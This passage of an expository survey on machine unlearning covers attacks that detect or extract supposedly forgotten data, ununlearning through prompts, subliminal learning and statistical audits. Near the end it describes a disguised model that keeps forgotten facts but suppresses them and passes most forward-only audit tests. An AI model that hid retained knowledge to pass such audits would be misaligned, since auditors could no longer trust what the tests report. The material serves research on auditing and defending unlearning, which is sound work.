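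The estimates are approximate. The organisers picked the cut-off points using the same models on which they measured the errors, which makes the attacks look slightly too successful. Using separate models for the two steps improved the scores a little but did not change the ranking. The organisers also discarded any cut-off that produced errors on only one side, assuming that a larger sample would have contained a few on the other. They looked only at confidence on the forgotten pictures, so the results don't measure differences elsewhere.

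To save computation, the organisers started all 512 unlearning runs in the competition from one original model. This can penalise a method for being too consistent. Suppose a method always turned the original model into the one-weight model with weight 0.374 from the earlier example. Retraining gives that weight 25 per cent of the time and one of the other three weights 75 per cent of the time, so an auditor could easily tell the method from retraining. In the later report, one of the most consistent entries did noticeably better when each run started from a different original model.

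Developers face a similar choice when they interpret $\varepsilon$, because in practice they have only one original model. An estimate over many original models measures how well the method works on average across training runs. An estimate from one original model is closer to their situation, but a method can do well on it only by adding enough randomness to imitate the whole range of retrained models.

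Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the compute required is a problem. If a developer has to retrain hundreds of models to check whether unlearning worked, retraining once instead of unlearning would have taken less compute. Developers could test a method once and then rely on it for later requests, but only if they had good reason to expect similar results on new data.

### Attacks on individual examples

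An auditor may fail to tell models apart only because the test was weak. Hayes and colleagues showed how much the strength of the test matters with 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. They applied each unlearning method to every classifier with 40 different forget sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method.

The first attack used the same decision rule for every picture. Against the two best methods, it could tell forgotten pictures from unseen ones less than 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The second attack used a separate rule for each picture, based on normal distributions fitted to the confidence of 128 models that had forgotten the picture and 128 that had never trained on it. Its advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

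The separate rules work better because retraining noise differs from picture to picture. A model that never saw either picture may be very confident about a typical horse and unsure about an unusual one, so the same high confidence can be normal for the first and suspicious for the second. For the same reason, an auditor who averages over many people's addresses could miss Ilse Brandt's.

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a language model from Google, using 20 unlearned models and 20 comparison models. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and three sets of 100 invented ones, then tried to remove one set. The stronger attack was at least 80 per cent accurate except when they tried to remove random strings. An accuracy of 80 per cent would imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, if the comparison models were properly retrained. But the comparison models had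 trained on none of the invented sets, whereas the unlearned models had kept two. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from data that nobody had tried to remove.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that even separate rules understate the problem if the auditor tests randomly chosen examples. Most random examples are easy to protect, so the researchers attack the most vulnerable ones. For a method based on gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, their attack correctly identified at least 20 per cent of its targets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. For seven-token sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, it identified up to 54 per cent at the same false alarm rate.

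These are success rates of an attack, not estimates of $\varepsilon$. If the same rates held for a test that separates unlearned from retrained models, they would imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.0 and 4.0, respectively, with $\delta = 0$. Naderloui and colleagues measure the two separately. One attack uses only the final model to predict whether an example was unlearned or never in the training data. The other predicts whether an answer comes from an unlearned or a retrained model, and they use it to judge how well unlearning imitates retraining.

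An attack can succeed even if the model no longer holds the knowledge. When Hayes and colleagues made PaLM 2 unlearn random strings, the attack did worst after two passes through the forget set. After ten passes it did as well as before unlearning, because the model now found the strings far less likely than a model that had never seen them would. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving out each string once its probability had fallen to the level typical of models that had never seen it. But unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of many that had been left out, and the attack was still right more than 75 per cent of the time.

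## What a model can know without having seen the data

The sentence "Ada lives in Lisbon" appears once in a model's training data, on a conference website. Ada asks the developer to remove it, and the developer retrains from scratch without it. But the remaining data include a staff page that lists Ada as an accountant at a freight firm, and a business directory that lists only one office for the firm, in Lisbon. Nobody put these pages in the forget set, because neither mentions her home.

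Anyone can ask the retrained model where Ada works and where the firm has its office, and conclude that Ada probably lives in Lisbon. The model may also draw this conclusion itself, either by writing out the steps or because it linked the two facts during training. Ada might commute from another town, but if nine in ten people with such jobs live in the city where they work, a well-informed model should give Lisbon a probability of about 90 per cent. So premise 2 of the developer's inference, that a retrained model lacks the knowledge, can be false even after a flawless retraining.

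### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a stricter goal. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows before unlearning, $U$ the facts that unlearning removes, and $R$ a set of logical rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ if

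$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

For Ada, the rule would be that people live where their employer has its only office. To deeply unlearn where she lives, the developer must also remove the fact about either her employer or the firm's location. Each of these pairs of facts is a minimal set. Wu and colleagues measure recall, the share of a minimal set that a method removes, using whichever set gives the highest share. If retraining without the conference page removes only the fact about her home, its recall is 1/2, so even the gold standard fails this test.

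Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four language models, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. The study's 48 rules allow some of these facts to be deduced from others. For example, Wyatt Ross must be Camila Flores's child because her husband, Xavier Ross, is Wyatt's father. The methods removed the target fact without much damage. But they either left enough related facts to deduce it or also removed more than 20 per cent of the irrelevant facts, even though they had to make only one fact impossible to deduce.

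In these deductions, the researchers treat each rule as certain and apply the rules themselves. Real inferences are often weaker. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so these facts make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

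Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, map which facts support one another, taking the model's confidence into account. They report that removing selected supporting facts makes the model forget much more deeply while keeping it useful. In Ada's case, though, the developer would have to make the model forget either where she works or where the firm is, and the firm may want customers to find it.

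### Inference during training

A model can also combine evidence from many documents without writing out any reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One training example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it on a circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually identifies the right one.

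All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no single example revealed the answer. After about 5,000 examples per place, the models named the right city (Paris, for City 50337) 56 per cent of the time. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

The models could in principle have recalled the distances and worked out the answer when asked. To check how plausible this was, the researchers put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. That model essentially failed, so the fine-tuned models had probably learned the locations during training.

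In another experiment, each example was a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for the two biases. No single flip states the bias, so a developer who wanted to delete this fact would find no document that contains it.

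Later work found that models can infer facts about themselves in this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training data to interpret later examples.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary training data. Treutlein and colleagues built their datasets around a few hidden facts, whereas Ada's employer may appear on only one page among billions. The models they tested also did poorly on some tasks, and the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, which suggests the ability may improve with scale.

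Models also fail at some apparently simple inferences. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions about B. It also cites failures to chain two facts without writing out the steps. A retrained model might therefore answer questions about Ada's employer and the firm's address but not about where she lives. This protects her very little, because someone can ask for the two facts separately.

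### Copies that the forget set misses

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested premise 2 by retraining models. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for documents where a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 passages.

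Next, the researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch. It could still complete about 40 per cent of them, roughly 60,000, word for word. Even when they deleted all text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the resulting model could still complete about 1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues searched the data for a random selection of the passages that survived the weaker filter and found near-copies every time, so most of these survivors did not require much reasoning. Under the stricter filter, the survivors were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no passage that a model had produced without either similar text or an obvious pattern to follow. This is some reassurance for Ilse Brandt. Her house number follows no pattern, so a retrained model is unlikely to produce it unless another document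 reveals it.

The 40 per cent figure is also probably much too high for text about an obscure person. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with another model, finds that many memorised passages are software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, unlike a parish newsletter.

Searching for copies can still miss documents that look nothing like the original. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a recent text. The random errors differed between versions, while the correct tokens kept recurring. Even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. The search can also miss an ordinary paraphrase, such as "Ada's flat in Lisbon has a view of the river".

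### Skills and information in the prompt

Some knowledge doesn't depend on any particular document. If a developer deletes every page containing the equation 17 × 23 = 391 from the training data, a model that can multiply will still get the answer right. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the model's ability to multiply, which it learned from many other pages.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that must not know about tigers. At first, the model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer can make it forget tigers, but it still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

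Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", and point out that it can happen even after exact unlearning. No method removes knowledge more thoroughly than never training on it, yet a model that has never seen a tiger can still learn about one from a prompt. They conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to be imperfect. They argue from examples and report no experiments, so they don't show how often this works or how much a user has to explain.

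What the user must already know also matters. Someone who types in Ada's address and gets it back has learned nothing, but someone who describes a dangerous substance without naming it may get back instructions they could not have written. Reintroducing knowledge in a prompt is therefore a much bigger problem for dangerous abilities than for private facts, and Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy aside.

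### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can even acquire a trait from data that don't seem to mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, in answers such as "Purrfect!"

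Cloud and colleagues explained the effect mathematically for a teacher and student with the same starting weights. The idea is easiest to see in a model with a single output $f$. If acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, its output on an input $x$ changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta$. One training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights by about $\eta\,(\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta)\,\nabla f(x)$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

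$$\Delta \cdot \eta\,(\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta)\,\nabla f(x) = \eta\,(\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so for small changes the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about. For example, let a model predict $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. The teacher learns to output 1 for the input (1, 1) by raising both weights to 0.5. The student learns only to copy the teacher's output of 0.5 for the input (1, 0), which raises its first weight to 0.5. The student then outputs 0.5 for (1, 1), half the teacher's output, although it never trained on that input.

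In a deep network, the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others, so the same training data may affect a student with different starting weights quite differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is why transfer requires the teacher and student to have the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two families of language models. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs, a Qwen student named dogs as its favourite 5.2 per cent of the time, down from 10.1 per cent before training.

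However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different starting weights. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small language models, and for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models.

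| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these effects were statistically significant, so transfer does not require the same starting weights. But the effect was usually far weaker without them, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. When students learned instead from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

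Subliminal learning can also transfer skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which could not have been in any earlier training data. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to ordinary requests, after filtering out digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data.

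This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation. For counting letters, which the base model could already do to some extent, training on the teacher's text alone raised accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

This matters for unlearning if the remaining data include text written by the original model, which had trained on the forget set. Retraining from new random weights protects a developer fairly well, because the transfer is then usually weak. Starting from the same base model and repeating only the fine-tuning is riskier. The experiments transferred preferences, skills and trained reactions, but did not test whether a single private fact, such as Ada's address, can transfer this way.

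### When deletion requests depend on the model

Other people's deletion requests can also cause the remaining data to reveal a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah (2023) show in *Forget Unlearning* that even retraining from scratch doesn't protect a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing a published model.

In their example, the model is the sum of its data. The original data are either $\{-2, -1, 2\}$ or $\{-2, 1, 2\}$, and an observer wants to know whether the middle number was $-1$ or $1$. The first dataset gives a published sum of $-1$ and the second gives $1$. Everyone knows that if the sum is negative, the owners of all negative numbers ask for deletion, and otherwise the owners of all positive numbers do.

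In the first case, only 2 remains, so the retrained model is 2. In the second, only $-2$ remains, so the retrained model is $-2$. Although retraining worked perfectly both times, an observer who sees only the retrained model can tell whether the deleted number was $-1$ or 1, because that number determined which others stayed.

Their Theorem 3.1 extends this to a series of requests that each change one record. It states that some algorithm satisfies the definition of unlearning with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, even for requests that depend on earlier models, and still gives away a record deleted at step $i > 3$. An adversary who knows how the requests depend on the published models can identify the record from a single later model with probability at least

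$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{i-3}$$

This is 50 per cent at step 4 and over 99 per cent at step 10. The adversary doesn't need to see any earlier model or request.

The theorem shows only that such an algorithm exists. A sum of three numbers reveals far more about each one than a language model reveals about most of its documents, and real people don't follow such a strict rule. Chourasia and Shah also give a more realistic example. If a model reveals that a man was in its training data, many members of his group may ask for their own data to be deleted. The next model then represents the group poorly, which can reveal that he belonged to it.

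To prevent this, they require the algorithms to protect the remaining records with differential privacy, so that a published model can't reveal much for people to react to. If $\varepsilon_{dd}$ limits what a model reveals about a deleted record when requests don't depend on earlier models, and $\varepsilon_{dp}$ limits what it reveals about each remaining record, the limit for people who have seen $p$ earlier models is

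$$\varepsilon_{dd} + p\,\varepsilon_{dp}$$

With $\varepsilon_{dd} = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_{dp} = 0.05$ and four earlier models, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Chourasia and Shah measure these limits with a different formula from the one used in certified unlearning, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. They also prove that deletion can't be private in this setting unless the remaining records have some protection.

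### Removing data and removing knowledge

Defenders of unlearning can reply that it only promises to remove what the forget set contributed. If the original model gives Lisbon a 99 per cent probability and the retrained model gives it 90 per cent, the conference page contributed nine percentage points. By that standard, unlearning succeeds when the probability falls to 90 per cent. The remaining 90 per cent comes from the staff page and the business directory, which Ada didn't ask anyone to remove.

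This defends the definition well, because Ada's request gives the developer no obvious right to delete the firm's address. Shumailov and colleagues likewise distinguish unlearning for privacy, which concerns particular training data, from unlearning for content regulation, which concerns knowledge from any source.

But a page's contribution depends on which other pages remain. If two websites carry the sentence about Ada and nothing else links her to Lisbon, deleting one copy may not change the probability that the model names Lisbon, while deleting the second as well might lower it from 99 to 5 per cent. A developer who honours only the first deletion request then removes that copy's entire contribution but leaves the model just as likely to name her city.

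The reply also requires that the remaining data not depend on the forget set. The business directory meets this condition because it would exist even if the conference page had never mentioned Ada. But if the remaining data include text generated by the old model, or if other people delete their records because of what that model revealed, some of the forget set's contribution can survive retraining. Chourasia and Shah therefore compare the unlearned model with the output of a process that never had access to the deleted record or to any requests it influenced.

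Even where the reply succeeds, making it means giving up the claim that the knowledge is absent. The developer can truthfully tell Ada that the conference page no longer affects the model, but can't conclude that the model doesn't know where she lives. This concession matters more for a dangerous skill, because the people at risk care whether the model has the skill, not which documents it came from.

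## What measured comparisons with retrained models have missed

A developer who stops claiming that a model doesn't know an address can still claim that the model resembles a retrained one. To check this, an auditor must choose which questions to ask and what to measure in the answers. Suppose the auditor asks "Where does Ilse Brandt live?" and neither the unlearned model nor a retrained one gives her address. The models resemble each other on that question, but the unlearned model may still complete "Please send Ilse Brandt's parcel to" with the right street when the retrained one doesn't.

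### What a comparison can leave out

The wording of a question affects how much an unlearned model reveals. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares English paraphrases of the same questions by how likely each makes the correct answer. After unlearning, paraphrases that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", beat other types in 67.6 per cent of comparisons, and those that changed the word order did so in 41.7 per cent. These figures only rank the paraphrases against one another, so they don't show how much knowledge remained. The modal-verb paraphrases had also done best before unlearning, but an auditor who varied only the word order would still have missed the most revealing wordings.

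*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics* (2025) criticises metrics that rely on a fixed set of reference answers, because other prompts may still elicit the knowledge. It proposes comparing the probabilities that the unlearned model and the reference model assign to text the models themselves generate. This covers far more than a fixed list of questions, but an address that a model very rarely produces would rarely appear in the generated text.

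Averages can hide differences too. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared the predictions of unlearned and retrained models one example at a time and found that differences can be concentrated in a few places. An unlearned model may also give similar answers to a retrained one but differ internally. A 2026 paper on hidden-state leakage, also titled *Do LLMs Really Forget?* like the earlier paper about Mount Fuji, reports that unlearning methods suppressed sensitive outputs but left the knowledge in the model's internal representations. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, use "pseudo-convergence" to describe models that produce outputs resembling those of retrained models but still hold traces of the deleted data.

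Yoon and colleagues recommend that developers name the exact reference model they use and say how they trained it, especially if it is only a substitute for full retraining. Without this information, nobody can tell whether an ability that survives unlearning is left over from the forget set or whether a retrained model would have it too.

### Measuring knowledge in nats

Language models assign a probability to every possible answer, so an auditor can detect knowledge that a model never states outright. The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. If a model gives the correct answer probability $p$, then

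$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is measured in nats, and a lower NLL means the model gives the answer a higher probability. A model that gives "Lisbon" a probability of 90 per cent has an NLL of 0.11 nats on that answer, and one that gives it 5 per cent has an NLL of 3.0 nats. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in probability, and a difference of three nats to a factor of about 20. When researchers average the NLL over the tokens of a longer answer, these factors apply to a typical token, not to the whole answer.

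### Invented facts and a matched reference

To measure what a comparison misses, researchers need to know exactly what each model was trained on. In a July 2026 preprint, Yang and Yeung therefore used invented facts, each linking two made-up names by some relation. They continued training existing language models on four facts to be forgotten and four to be retained, each in three phrasings, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text.

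For each of these models they built a reference by repeating the same training without the four forget facts. They started from the existing models rather than from random weights, but this matters little here because the names were invented after those models were trained. The retained facts make the task harder because a developer can't simply go back to the model from before the extra training. Going back raises the NLL on the retained facts to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the reference.

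Yang and Yeung used nine open models from five families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2), each with five random seeds. For each of the 45 combinations, they applied several unlearning methods at different settings, producing 820 candidate models in total.

They also measured retraining noise by building the reference three times for one cell in each family and comparing each fact's NLL between versions. The 90th percentile of these gaps ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. So even genuine retrainings can differ by a factor of 2.5 in the probability they give a fact, and by a factor of about 19 in Qwen, the noisiest family. With only three versions per family, these percentiles are uncertain.

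Results for image classifiers can also vary widely between seeds. *SUPREME* (2026) reports a method whose accuracy on the forget set averaged 49 percentage points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten seeds. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for repeating both the original training and the unlearning with several seeds.

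### Matching only the familiar phrasings

A common way to judge unlearning is to compare a candidate model's predicted probabilities with those of a retrained model on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that did well on this criterion and tested them on paraphrases not used in training or unlearning. On average, the candidates' negative log-likelihood on the forget facts was 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned (95 per cent confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). They therefore assigned the correct answers about 17 times the probability expected if they had never learned those facts.

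For a single fact in a Qwen model, a gap of that size would be within retraining noise. But noise should push some scores up and others down, so it can't explain why the average over many candidates is so far below the level for unknown facts.

The three methods that train the model on particular phrasings did worst on held-out paraphrases, which revealed leftover knowledge in 77 to 87 per cent of the candidates they produced. One of them, KL reversion, trains the model to match an earlier version of itself on the forget facts and its current version on the retained ones. The other two, gradient ascent and a related method called NPO, lower the probability the model gives to the forget facts.

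Methods that edit the weights directly removed the facts across phrasings, but also damaged the retained facts. In task-vector negation, for instance, the developer trains a copy of the earlier model on the forget facts alone, records how its weights change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the model. The change includes whatever is needed to express the fact in general, so this method depends less on the exact wording.

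### How many comparison facts a test needs

The test for leftover knowledge ranks changes in NLL. For each forget fact, Yang and Yeung calculated the change in NLL from the model before it was trained on any invented facts to the candidate. They did the same for invented facts that no model had been trained on. If the candidate has lost the knowledge, the two sets of changes should be mixed together in the ranking. If the forget facts have mostly lower values, the candidate probably still has it.

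With four forget facts and four unseen ones, the clearest possible sign of leftover knowledge is that all four forget facts rank below all four unseen ones. If the candidate knew none of them, every way of placing the forget facts among the eight ranks would be equally likely. There are 70 ways, so this result has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. In general, with $m$ forget facts and $n$ unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value is

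$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

Each cell had up to 20 candidates, and every model tested adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 candidates, the standard correction requires the strongest result to have a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so a p-value of 0.014 is not enough, although it would normally count as significant at the 5 per cent level. The test with four unseen facts can never produce a p-value that low, and it excluded none of the 820 candidates, however well they remembered the forget facts.

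Raising the number of unseen facts to 16 gives $\binom{20}{4} = 4{,}845$ possible placements and lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.0002. The test then excluded 498 candidates. For 238 of them, all four forget facts ranked below all 16 unseen ones. The candidates were the same as before, so they had appeared to succeed only because there were so few comparison facts.

The formula also applies to Ilse Brandt's one address. An auditor who tests a single model needs at least 19 invented addresses for comparison before any result can be significant at the 5 per cent level, and one who tests 20 candidates needs at least 399. Adding invented addresses is easy because it requires only more questions, with no further training. Even with the minimum number, the test may miss a small amount of leftover knowledge.

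### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

The other 322 candidates passed, but this means only that the test found no clear sign of leftover knowledge. Showing that a candidate is close to a model that never learned the facts requires an equivalence test. This test assumes that the difference is at least as large as some tolerance, whereas an ordinary test assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence of one. A model passes an equivalence test only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions.

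Suppose the tolerance is 0.93 nats and an auditor estimates a difference of 0.3 nats, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.2. The interval includes zero, so the auditor has found no significant difference. It also includes values above 0.93, so the auditor hasn't shown equivalence either. A weak test makes both outcomes more likely. If more data narrowed the interval to between 0.1 and 0.5, the difference would be significant, but the models would be equivalent for the auditor's purpose.

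Yang and Yeung found that only 28 per cent of the 322 candidates were equivalent to a never-learned state at a tolerance of 0.93 nats. The median gap was 1.93 nats, a factor of about seven in probability. The other 72 per cent don't all retain knowledge. Some may have made the facts less likely than unknown ones, which the ranking test doesn't penalise. Others may be within the tolerance, but four forget facts in each cell are too few to confirm it.

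The number of candidates that pass depends heavily on the tolerance. Yang and Yeung later compared candidates directly with the reference and allowed each family a tolerance equal to its own retraining noise. In 15 of the 45 cells, a total of 38 candidates met all the conditions, which also limited damage to other knowledge. Of these, 29 were Qwen models, the family with the widest tolerance. Only four candidates passed when the strictest tolerance, 0.82 nats, was applied to every family.

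In the 15 cells where some candidate passed, the candidate that best matched the reference on familiar phrasings was on average 5.17 nats away from it on new ones, compared with 0.80 nats for the candidate chosen by the new conditions. Yang and Yeung point out that this comparison isn't fair, since their conditions select for closeness on these same new phrasings. But the 5.17 nats do show that a candidate chosen on familiar phrasings can be far from the reference on new ones.

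### Tests that retrained models fail

An auditor also needs to check that a retrained model would pass. Yang and Yeung first tried fixed thresholds. Besides passing the ranking test, a candidate had to have an NLL of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. It also had to pass a round-trip test, in which they retaught it the forget facts and measured how far its other predictions then differed from the original model's. If unlearning did no lasting damage, the difference should be small.

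Only three of the 820 candidates met all these conditions, but the thresholds were too strict for these models. The reference itself met all the conditions in only one of 45 cells. The original model, which had trained on the retained facts and forgotten nothing, still missed the threshold for those facts in 41 cells. It also failed the round-trip test in 31, mainly because any extra training causes some drift.

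The ranking test did much better on fresh paraphrases that the researchers had set aside and used only once. It rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44, so it is useful for catching models that nobody has tried to disguise.

The ranking test was less reliable against models that hid their knowledge. Yang and Yeung built a version of the original model that kept all the forget facts but suppressed the answers. The ranking test alone accepted it in 28 of 45 cells. In 12 cells it passed every forward-only test, which involve querying the model and reading off probabilities without further training or access to the weights. The suppression had a fixed strength and passed only where the resulting scores happened to be close to the reference's, so 12 in 45 does not estimate what a determined developer could achieve. A second disguise, which worked more consistently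 across phrasings, passed the ranking test in 10 cells.

These results don't rule out detection by other means. Yang and Yeung note that a suppressed model relearns the facts almost immediately, so a short round of training would reveal the suppression. They limit their claims to models produced by ordinary methods, without trying to defeat the test. Their main experiments are also small, using models with at most 1.7 billion weights and four forget facts at a time. Real personal information is also less cleanly separated from other text than an invented name is.

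### Choosing without a retrained model

Developers who use approximate unlearning usually have no retrained model to serve as a reference. Yang and Yeung ask when it is possible to select a good candidate anyway. Let $\tau^*$ be the NLL that a retrained model would have on the forget facts, and let $X$ be what the auditor can observe: the candidates' NLLs on those facts, their round-trip results, and the original model's NLLs on facts it never learned. Under two assumptions, a rule based on $X$ that always selects an adequate candidate exists if and only if

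$$\tau^* = g(X)$$

for some function $g$. In other words, the auditor must be able to work out from the observations how much a retrained model would know.

Ada's case shows why. In one situation, the staff page and the business directory remain in the data, and a retrained model gives Lisbon a probability of 90 per cent. In another, neither source exists, and it gives 5 per cent. Suppose the developer has one candidate at 90 per cent and one at 5 per cent, and the auditor observes the same things in both situations. Any fixed rule then chooses the same candidate both times. By the first assumption, no candidate is adequate in both situations, so the rule is wrong in one of them.

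For the other direction, suppose the auditor can calculate $\tau^*$. They discard every candidate with an NLL below $\tau^*$ and choose the one with the best round-trip result among the rest. The second assumption is that this candidate is close to the retrained model. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that both assumptions are strong. The impossibility also applies only to auditors with this limited information. An auditor who could read the remaining data might find the staff page and the directory.

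For the invented facts in the main experiments, the auditor can estimate $\tau^*$ because a model that never saw them should treat them like any other unknown facts. This assumption fails for TOFU, a widely used benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. Yang and Yeung used an existing version of Phi-1.5, a small language model, that had been trained on 90 per cent of the benchmark but not on the forget set. Its NLL on the forget set was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 nats for questions and answers that no model had seen.

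The retrained model can partly infer the answers from the style of the rest of the benchmark. None of the 16 candidates could therefore reach the level for unknown facts, and the ranking test rejected all of them with each of three seeds. By that standard, even a perfect match to the retrained model would count as leftover knowledge. The result also shows that a low negative log-likelihood (NLL) doesn't always mean a model knows the fact, because it may partly reflect how predictable the answer's wording is.

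Yang and Yeung suggest a way to recognise such cases without retraining. The auditor gives the model from before the extra training the relevant evidence in a prompt and measures its NLL on the forgotten fact. If the model can now predict the fact well, a retrained model probably could too. In a controlled experiment with varying amounts of evidence, the method estimated how much higher a retrained model's NLL would be than the original's. The estimates ranked the cases almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but were off by 1.7 nats on average, more than half of the 2.9 nats between Ada's two situations. The auditor must also know what evidence to include, and nobody would include the article about Ilse Brandt's garden unless they already knew it revealed her address.

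### Slightly altered pictures

For image classifiers, an auditor can look for the same kind of blind spot by altering the pictures instead of the wording. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, which they presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, add a little random noise to forgotten pictures and check whether a model still recognises them. They define the residual knowledge of a picture $x$ with label $y$ as

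$$r_{\tau}(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

Here $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is a retrained model, and $x'$ is a randomly altered copy of $x$. The parameter $\tau$ controls the size of the changes. If the unlearned model recognises 90 out of 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still has some knowledge of the original picture.

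Hsu and colleagues argue that certified unlearning doesn't prevent this. In one sense it does, because recognising a given altered picture, like any other property of a model, must be about as common after unlearning as after retraining. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that a particular unlearned model will agree with a particular retrained one.

Their proof that such disagreements are inevitable is less convincing. It relies on a lemma that compares how likely each procedure is to produce a given model. The two probabilities differ by a factor of more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ for at most a fraction

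$$\frac{2\delta}{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

of models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 2.1 per cent. The argument then treats this upper limit as the actual frequency. Yet retraining from scratch satisfies the same certificate, and there the two probabilities never differ at all.

The second part of the argument is geometric. If two models disagree on at least half of all points on a high-dimensional sphere, then almost every other point is very close to one where they disagree. For inputs with 3,072 numbers, the size of a small colour picture, fewer than one point in seven million is more than a tenth of the sphere's radius from a disagreement. But most points on such a sphere look like static, so this doesn't show how often the models disagree near real photographs.

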